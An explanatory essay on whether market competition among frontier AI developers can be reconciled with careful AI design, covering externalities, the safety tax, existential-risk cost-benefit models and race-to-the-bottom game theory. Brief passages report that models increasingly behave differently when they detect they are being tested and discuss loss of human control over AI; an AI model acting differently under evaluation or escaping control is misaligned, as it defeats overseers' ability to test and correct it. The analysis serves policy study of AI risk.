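# Can market competition and careful AI design be reconciled? Incentives and institutions

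## The question and the economics it needs

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They work within a market economy, or capitalism, in which mostly private owners decide what to produce, guided by prices and competition. A company can make its system safer by testing it for longer, restricting what it may do or holding it back from sale, but these steps take time, use computing power or reduce revenue, and rivals may skip them. Makers of cars, drugs and aircraft have faced the same tension. The question for AI is whether incentives and institutions can lead firms that compete for profit to design their systems as carefully as society would want, without replacing the market.

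Society would want less than the most care possible, because every precaution uses resources and delays the system's benefits. At some point, these losses outweigh the harm that one more precaution would prevent. The worry is that competing firms stop well before that point.

### What careful design consists of

Careful design covers the choices in building, testing and releasing an AI system that lower the risk of harm but sacrifice some speed, performance or revenue. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly describe a responsible developer as one that tests its systems, studies their likely social effects, delays a release when the evidence is not yet good enough and abandons projects that cannot meet a high standard. Five choices illustrate this.

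A developer must decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find its weak points. Longer red-teaming finds more faults but can't guarantee that none remain. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a risk isn't necessarily low because a red team failed to find it, and that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The developer therefore has to judge when to stop, and a rival's launch date can influence that judgment.

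It must also decide what an agent may do without approval. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. An agent that waits for approval before deleting files or spending money is safer but saves its user less work. Askell and colleagues give a similar example, a cap on the speed of self-driving vehicles.

A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks or pathogens will also turn away some honest security researchers and biologists. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' own figures. No outsider has verified the number, but a company probably wouldn't advertise it unless wrongful refusals bothered customers.

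Staged release means opening a system to a small group first and widening access later, or reserving some versions for users the developer has vetted. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The company sells it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, and so gives up sales it could have made to others.

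The fifth choice is whether to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. A company that relies on its models this heavily slows its engineers whenever it holds a new model back for more checks. Customers never see this choice, so they can hardly reward a company for waiting.

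### Why a market can supply too little care

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of some harm by p, where H is the harm's value in money. Society gains from the precaution whenever c is less than pH. A firm that cares only about profit and expects to bear a share s of the harm takes the precaution only when c is less than spH. The firm therefore skips precautions that cost between spH and pH, even though society would gain from them. In a hypothetical example, an extra month of testing might cost $50 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. The month is worth $100 million to society but only $25 million to a firm that would bear a quarter of the loss, so the firm releases its product without the extra testing.

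A share s below one usually reflects an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, so the product's cost to society can differ from the cost of developing it. They add that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. The argument implies that firms will invest too little in safety, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall will be.

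A public good is hard to keep anyone from using, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model, treats society's ability to check AI output as a public good. Everyone benefits when other people can spot AI mistakes and train the next generation to do so. In the model, people who hand their thinking over to AI consider the loss of their own skill but not the small loss to everyone else, so society ends up with less of this ability than it would choose. Published safety research also resembles a public good, since rivals can use it without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists these spillovers and high upfront costs among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research.

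Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows something important that the other cannot observe. AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how such asymmetry can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars withdraw them, average quality falls and the price drops again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents: good governance earns less than it should because the other party to a transaction cannot see whether an agent is well governed. On this reasoning, an audit or a certificate has value because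 it is costly to fake.

Ignorance that both sides share is a different problem, which disclosure does not solve. These systems run on neural networks, programs that even their makers find hard to interpret. A developer that is overconfident about p will skip worthwhile precautions even if it would bear all the harm itself.

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, each pursuing their own interests, produce a result that is worse for society than another achievable one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the most serious candidate in AI, in which firms capture the gains from frontier development but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about release and scaling. Identifying a market failure does not establish that a government would do better. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that badly designed regulation can discourage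 innovation and even increase the risk to the public.

### Three kinds of harm

How far a firm's own interest protects people depends largely on who gets hurt.

Harm to paying customers is the easiest kind for a market to handle. If a coding agent corrupts a client's database, the client notices, complains and may leave or sue. Many clients are also large enough to run their own trials. More than 1,900 of Anthropic's clients each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September 2026. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds far less evidence of distorted incentives for product accidents, and for frequent minor ones, than for catastrophes. But most users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, don't pay. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million people do, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest can also leave, but OpenAI loses no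 subscription revenue when they do.

Products can harm third parties, meaning people who did not buy them. If a court system buys biased software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer. Faulty brakes, another of Askell and colleagues' examples, endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. These victims cannot respond by refusing to buy the product, and some, such as future generations, cannot complain at all. Pressure on companies to prevent such harm has to come from courts, governments, or customers and employees who care about strangers.

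A catastrophe that also destroys AI firms, such as a loss of human control over AI systems or their use for mass killing, is only partly an externality, because the company's owners and staff would be among the victims. But a firm cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its stock-market listing, did $15 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* predicts that companies will underweight extreme risks for this reason. A market that does not survive a disaster also cannot adjust in response to it.

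*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Such an accident could ruin the reputation of every AI company, including the careful ones, even if it left most people unharmed. Each firm's care therefore also protects its rivals, and because the firm gets only part of the benefit, it has a reason to take less care.

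### Who competes, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The closest rivalry, between OpenAI and Anthropic, began with a disagreement about safety. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely.

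Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI, the company its founders left. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion. Its revenue was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cautions that the two companies have counted revenue differently. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations.

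Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, has been gaining users. Meta released seven models in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February. Tech Trenches' *Five Little Pigs*, a commentary scathing about all five companies, puts xAI's 2025 loss at $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, compete at lower prices. They cannot withdraw the parameters once they have published them. The same commentary puts the cost of running GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, at about a sixth of that of the leading American models. Amazon released its first open model in December.

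These companies compete for business customers, especially for programming work, and for subscribers and advertisers. They compete partly on price, and Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. They also compete by releasing models quickly. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 over the year to that date. Several of the chief executives had endorsed a slower pace in September, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes, but the launches continued.

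They also compete for computing power, and have promised to pay for a great deal of it. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, with some $70 billion due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). OpenAI's commitments are around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The companies must pay these bills even while a finished model is still in testing, which makes delay harder to afford.

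### Market demand, liability and regulation

Companies in other industries face the same temptations, yet most people board aircraft without worrying much about safety. Askell and colleagues, all three at OpenAI when they wrote, attribute the usual pressure to make products safe to market demand, liability and regulation. They argue from economic theory and don't measure how AI companies behave, but they are precise about when each pressure works.

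Market demand encourages safety when buyers can learn how safe a product is, prefer safer products and pay more for them. The seller must also understand its own product and expect to deal with its customers for a long time. Buyers of AI rarely know how safe a system is, just as airline passengers cannot evaluate an aircraft's software. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that exposes everyone to the failures in the meantime, and some may be irreversible.

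Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can protect third parties whose interests market demand does not reflect. It works when a court can trace the harm to someone, the defendant can pay and the legal system keeps up with the technology. A gradual loss of trust in what people read online meets none of these conditions well, because no single company causes it. Bengio and colleagues see a similar difficulty when developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for a system. They leave open how serious this will be, and report that some experts still expect liability to secure basic protection.

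Regulation can act before anyone is hurt. To set the right level of strictness, a regulator must judge how risky a system is and keep pace with the technology. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by relocating, or countries may compete to attract them with laxer ones. In 2019 little regulation was aimed at AI. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to write safety practices into law, but that most practices remained voluntary and legislation still took years while models improved from month to month.

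To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that these companies are motivated only by profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared about nothing else can help make it true.

Competition can weaken all three pressures. A firm that would test thoroughly if it were sure of being first may cut its testing when rivals are close, and the rivals may then cut theirs. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not cut their testing in this way. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and demand already make drug makers bear much more of the cost of unsafe products, which keeps the minimum acceptable standard fairly high. If that is right, competition is compatible with care where institutions make firms bear enough of that cost, which they do not yet fully do in AI.

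How urgent the question is depends on the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in customers, data or research speed from releasing a capability first. Askell and colleagues assume that this advantage is at least moderate, but concede that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI created the mass market for chatbots in 2022 and still has a huge audience, but Anthropic, which launched Claude some months later, has overtaken it in revenue.

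## Short-term efficiency against long-term risk

A developer with no rivals would still have to decide how much to spend on careful design. Testing and delay cost money now, while the harm they are meant to prevent may be years away or never happen. This section sets competition aside for now to show how much of the problem would remain without it.

### The safety tax

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system safer. The tax varies with the design choice, and some safety measures benefit the developer more than they take away. Training a coding agent not to delete the wrong files makes it safer and also more useful, so any company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to do it. The tax on safeguards against misuse falls as they become more precise and turn away fewer honest users. If Anthropic's claim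 about Fable 5.2 is right, and the new safeguards stop as many attackers as the old ones did, the company cut this part of the tax by more than half in one version.

Some care also takes computing power, because safety research competes for chips with capability research and with paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes, without measuring it, that a developer at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research. He also assumes diminishing returns, so that raising the safety share from 5% to 20% makes safety knowledge build up only 1.5 times as fast. If that is roughly right, the first gains in safety knowledge take little computing power, and later gains of the same size take more.

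The precautions that take the most resources usually delay development by months. In Gan's model, a developer that halves its capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The delay is this short partly because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing.

The financial cost of a month's delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month, but a company that delays a new model would lose only part of its revenue because it can keep selling the old one. If the new model would raise sales by a hypothetical 5%, a month's delay would cost about $280 million in revenue, or more if customers left permanently. This is a guess at the order of magnitude. A proper measurement would need the companies' own figures on lost sales,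 diverted chips and staff time.

### Costs now, losses later

A discount rate is the percentage by which someone values a dollar less for each year they must wait for it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion now and averts an expected loss of $5 billion. A patient government might discount the future at 3% a year, while investors in a risky company might demand 12%. The table gives the value today of averting the loss and the smallest share of the loss that a firm would have to bear for the measure to be worth its price.

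| When the loss would occur | Discount rate | Value today | Share the firm must bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20 years | 3% | $2.77 billion | 36% |
| In 20 years | 12% | $0.52 billion | More than all of it |
| In 2 years | 3% | $4.71 billion | 21% |
| In 2 years | 12% | $3.99 billion | 25% |

When the loss is 20 years away, the firm's discount rate determines whether it pays. At 12%, it would refuse to pay $1 billion even if it expected to bear the whole loss.

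When the loss is two years off, the measure is well worth taking at either discount rate for anyone who would bear the whole loss. A firm that expects to bear only a tenth of it will refuse the measure at either rate, so making its investors as patient as the government would not change its decision. So if harm from AI is near, shareholders' impatience explains less of a firm's carelessness than the fact that others would bear most of the loss. In Gan's baseline, competition with rivals matters more than either factor, but this does not apply to a lone developer.

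### How much risk growth can justify

Human extinction is awkward to weigh in dollars against the gain of a much richer world. Economists often approach such choices by imagining a planner who decides for everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long such a planner would keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone.

Let g be the yearly growth in consumption, δ the yearly chance of extinction and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should continue with AI as long as g is greater than δv. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, and a year of life is commonly valued at about $250,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the gain from another year of AI is 10% and the expected loss is 6%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, v rises because a year of life becomes more valuable relative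 to extra consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%.

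If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, and the planner never starts, whichever value γ takes. Jones says that he made up both risk figures. He finds that the answer depends strongly on them and on γ, so anyone who claims that growth obviously justifies the risk, or obviously doesn't, is relying on numbers that nobody knows.

In a second version of the model, adopting AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction. The planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% if γ is 2, and 1.9% if γ is 3. Because wellbeing has a ceiling in the model, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

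### The benefits forgone

Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does. If AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Jones explains that deaths from cancer and from an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss, whereas extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer.

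Under the same assumption, an extra 0.5% of the population dies each year without this AI. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. A year in which nobody learns or fixes anything does not meet this threshold, so anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say how the time will be used.

The argument assumes that AI will halve the death rate, which nobody has shown, and new treatments would still have to go through trials and reach patients. Some of the gains might also come from specialised systems that pose little danger, so holding back the riskiest models would sacrifice fewer of them. Jones adds that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's chance of dying is the same. A planner who agreed with them would accept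 less risk.

In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future can make a planner more or less careful, depending on how AI affects life expectancy. If AI offers infinite wealth but doesn't change life expectancy, and γ is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

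### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In these calculations the planner can only take the gamble or refuse it, whereas careful design is meant to improve the odds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI is coming and calculates what share of GDP would be worth spending to make it safer.

He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when evaluating safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than GDP per head of about $85,000. How much of this to spend depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk.

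In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. For a planner who gives no weight to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending this much to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point is worthwhile because a very large number of lives are at stake.

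Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk without spending ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. He also varied how much of the removable risk a given sum would eliminate, from none to nearly all. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mainly when the risk was small or spending would barely reduce it. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

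These estimates are only as certain as their inputs, which are poorly known. If the risk in the main case is 0.1% instead of 1%, the optimal spending falls to zero. The least certain input is probably how effective the spending would be, since no one has funded AI safety on this scale, and a sudden increase might exhaust the supply of good projects or qualified people. Still, 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, well over twice the combined annualized third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. If even the low end of Jones's range is right, the companies could not pay for enough safety work out of their own revenue.

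The people who run a company may fear a catastrophe as much as anyone and still spend a tiny fraction of what the public would want on preventing it, because they are so few. If a company has 1,000 owners and staff, and each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, together they would pay $100 million. At the same rate, 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion.

### Waiting to learn about the risk

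A planner can also spread a new technology slowly and watch its effects. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves harmful, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

In the main example, the planner initially puts the probability of a coming disaster at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety, and the planner's estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption speeds up as the planner becomes more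 confident that the technology is safe. Waiting is worthwhile even though the planner is not especially risk-averse, because adoption might be impossible to reverse.

With damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, more of the benefit lies far in the future, so waiting a few years gives up a smaller share of the total. For technologies whose possible damage is smaller than their output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

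In this model, companies that bear only part of the damage switch too early, and sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A tax tailored to each sector could correct both mistakes, and barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen would partly correct them. Actual adoption has not followed the planner's schedule. ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch.

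The case for waiting depends largely on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of danger arrives with time, no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and faster when use is wider, so they learn nothing by waiting.

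A made-up example with two periods shows the effect. An AI product brings benefits of $1 billion per period, but there is a 35% chance that it is harmful and also does $4 billion of damage per period. Over the first period alone, releasing it has an expected loss of $400 million. But full release reveals whether the product is harmful, and if it is, the planner withdraws it. If it isn't, which has a 65% chance, society gains another $1 billion in the second period, worth $900 million today if the planner discounts by a tenth. That adds $585 million to the expected value and turns the loss into a gain of $185 million, so even a somewhat pessimistic planner should release the product.

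If nobody can withdraw the product, any damage continues in the second period, and the expected result is a loss of $760 million. Gans finds that irreversibility restores the case for caution, although a limited release can still be best when the odds are better than in this example. His argument for speed therefore applies to harms that people can notice and undo.

Many everyday harms from AI fit that description. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can correct it overnight after users find that it gives bad tax advice. Laboratory tests might miss the fault, especially if the model behaves differently when tested. An open-weight model that helps people make pathogens does not fit, because its developer cannot recall the copies. A loss of control does not fit either, because the first clear evidence might come too late to act on.

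Reversibility is also partly a design choice. Releasing a system in stages, building in a way to switch it off and having customers keep a working alternative all make mistakes easier to undo. Some of these precautions would let a developer release sooner, even though they are part of the safety tax.

Fear of regulation can also delay useful products. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The drop in patents did not necessarily leave patients worse off, but some of the lost inventions may have been good.

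### When a lone developer would choose the right date

A planner counts all the benefits and harm from releasing an AI system, while a company counts only its profit and the damages it expects to pay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company without rivals would still release its system at the best time for society when harm and benefit spill over to others in the same proportion. Suppose that a safe system would earn the company $1 billion and give customers a further $3 billion in value beyond what they pay, while an unsafe one would cost the company $2 billion in damages and leave others with $6 billion of uncompensated harm. The total benefit and the total harm are then each four times the company's share, so the company would choose the same release date as the planner.

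If the harm left to others were $18 billion, the company would tend to release too early. If a court made it pay for all the harm while its customers still enjoyed most of the benefit, it would tend to wait too long. Making a firm pay for more of the harm therefore does not always improve its timing. For catastrophic risks, the danger is almost certainly too little caution, because the losses could exceed what a company could pay. For a medical system that mostly benefits patients who pay little for it, too much caution is a real possibility.

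## Why rivals may all take less care than they would choose together

A company that would choose a sensible release date on its own may choose an earlier one if it has a rival. In a race to the bottom, each competitor takes less care because the others may do the same, and all end up less careful than they would have chosen to be together. They may not even gain market share, because companies that all cut their safety work keep much the same relative positions, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out.

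The argument has four premises: care slows a company down, being first is profitable, each company bears only part of the harm its haste could cause, and no company can make the others take the same care. If all four are true, a company that slows down alone loses business, and much of the danger remains.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two AI companies, or labs, compete for a profit of $100 billion. Each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win the profit. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance of winning. A catastrophe leaves both labs with nothing and costs outsiders $10,000 billion. The table gives expected values in billions of dollars, and all the numbers are invented.

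| | Chance of catastrophe | Lab A's profit | Lab B's profit | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | 49 | 49 | 200 |
| Only A rushes | 6% | 75.2 | 18.8 | 600 |
| Both rush | 10% | 45 | 45 | 1,000 |

If B is careful, A expects $75.2 billion from rushing and $49 billion from care. If B rushes, A expects $45 billion from rushing and $18.8 billion from care. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and each expects $4 billion less than if both had been careful.

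A binding agreement to be careful would end the race between the labs, raise their combined profit by $8 billion, and spare outsiders an expected loss of $800 billion. But outsiders would still face an expected loss of $200 billion, which the labs have no reason to consider. Suppose a further precaution, costing $2 billion, could lower the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. It would be worth $100 billion to outsiders but only $1 billion to the two labs together, so the labs would refuse it.

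### Whether care slows a lab and being first pays

A lab can do some extra safety work without slowing its research on more capable models by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a lab that does this mostly in the early part of a rapid advance. The simulated lab reaches each level of capability on the same date as it would have otherwise, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. The starting figures are assumptions, and the lab's customers get less service.

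Other precautions are themselves delays, such as testing longer before release or waiting before using a new model to build the next one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition encourages companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because this work is hard to separate from making a better product. But it also cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such tests are much less useful if a company would lose too much by stopping when the results are bad.

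Being first likely gives an AI developer several advantages. Choi and colleagues note that users' corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, and that customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. A lab with the best internal model can also use it to build the next one faster. RAND, an American research institute, describes a more extreme possibility, in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up.

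The evidence for a lasting advantage is weaker. Choi and colleagues cite research by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data helps less when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning from it. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite launching its chatbot later. But a race requires only that executives believe winning would bring a lasting advantage, and even a small gain from rushing can start one. In the two-lab game, a lab benefits from rushing if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than about 52%.

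### Whether fear of catastrophe would hold a lab back

The third premise, that a lab bears only part of the harm, seems doubtful if the catastrophe would destroy the lab and kill the people who run it. Suppose each lab would lose an additional sum in a catastrophe, representing its existing business and the lives of its owners and staff. Before counting this loss, a lab gains $26.2 billion by rushing, whatever its rival does, but rushing also raises the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points. Taking care is therefore the better choice for the lab if the additional loss exceeds $655 billion.

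That is more than six times the prize. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its stock-market listing, but much of that value presumably consists of profits that investors expect it to win from its rivals. Those profits are part of the prize as well as part of what Anthropic could lose, so it may not have enough to lose even at that valuation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, presents the objection with different assumptions. If nobody builds a superhuman AI, nothing changes. If somebody does, the builder loses control of it with probability q, in which case everyone suffers a loss D. Otherwise the winner gains W at the loser's expense. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it would rather pause with its rival whenever q is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good,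 and 50% if the loss and the gain are equally large.

But once one side is building, the other does better to build too, since it faces the danger anyway and might as well try to win. This is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each hunter will go after the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and will otherwise settle for a rabbit. Mutual restraint is then stable without punishment, but so is mutual racing. The two sides lack the assurance about each other that they need to choose restraint.

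In the two-lab game, a second racer adds as much danger as the first, so a lab that fears catastrophe enough holds back even if its rival doesn't. But a second racer adds no danger in the essay's game, because the outcome depends only on the winner's AI. The essay's author accepts, in a reply to a reader, that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, restraint can become the best choice whatever the rival does.

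The objection is correct that shared danger can make restraint worthwhile, but whether it does so for the companies depends on what their leaders believe and want. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. That would be enough to justify restraint if they considered losing control at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that a person who expects to die of old age without advanced AI might value winning far more.

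In other models too, the game depends on the assumptions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk. In the preprint's model, both sides may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. The result depends on the gap between the rivals, how bad losing control would be, the winner's advantage, and how sure the rivals are that this advantage exists. RAND's model of a race between countries suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

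### Whether one company can restrain the others

Several chief executives accept the fourth premise. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he said he thought so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The title of Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) suggests that by September OpenAI also wanted outside help.

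A promise is hard to enforce partly because it is hard to check. The New Indian Express observes that, from the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. Competition law may also hinder an agreement between companies, and Amodei has asked for a waiver.

A company that cannot bind its rivals may still influence them. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, summarises a model in which one firm's commitment to move slowly leads the others to slow down too, provided the firm could not quietly abandon that commitment. How much the others slow down varies greatly between models.

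### How the number of rivals affects the danger

The formal models of this race go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves all the teams with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) emphasises.

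The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it values a rival's victory no more than a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity. If it chose more, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Two equally capable teams with any enmity would cut safety to zero. This result is extreme because the smallest difference in score decides who wins. In reality, customers might still choose a slightly slower rival.

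*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger proportion to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster.

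They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose from the arrival of AGI, while below it they expect to gain. Suppose, for example, that four labs are already racing for a $100 billion prize, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every lab $30 billion, including one that stayed out. A fifth lab that stays out expects to lose $15 billion. If it joins, it raises the chance of catastrophe to 52% but has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to $6 billion, so it joins, even though all five would have been better off if nobody had raced.

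*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. The result could explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. UChicago Harris reports that it also implies a firm may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that applied to every firm would relieve the pressure to keep up.

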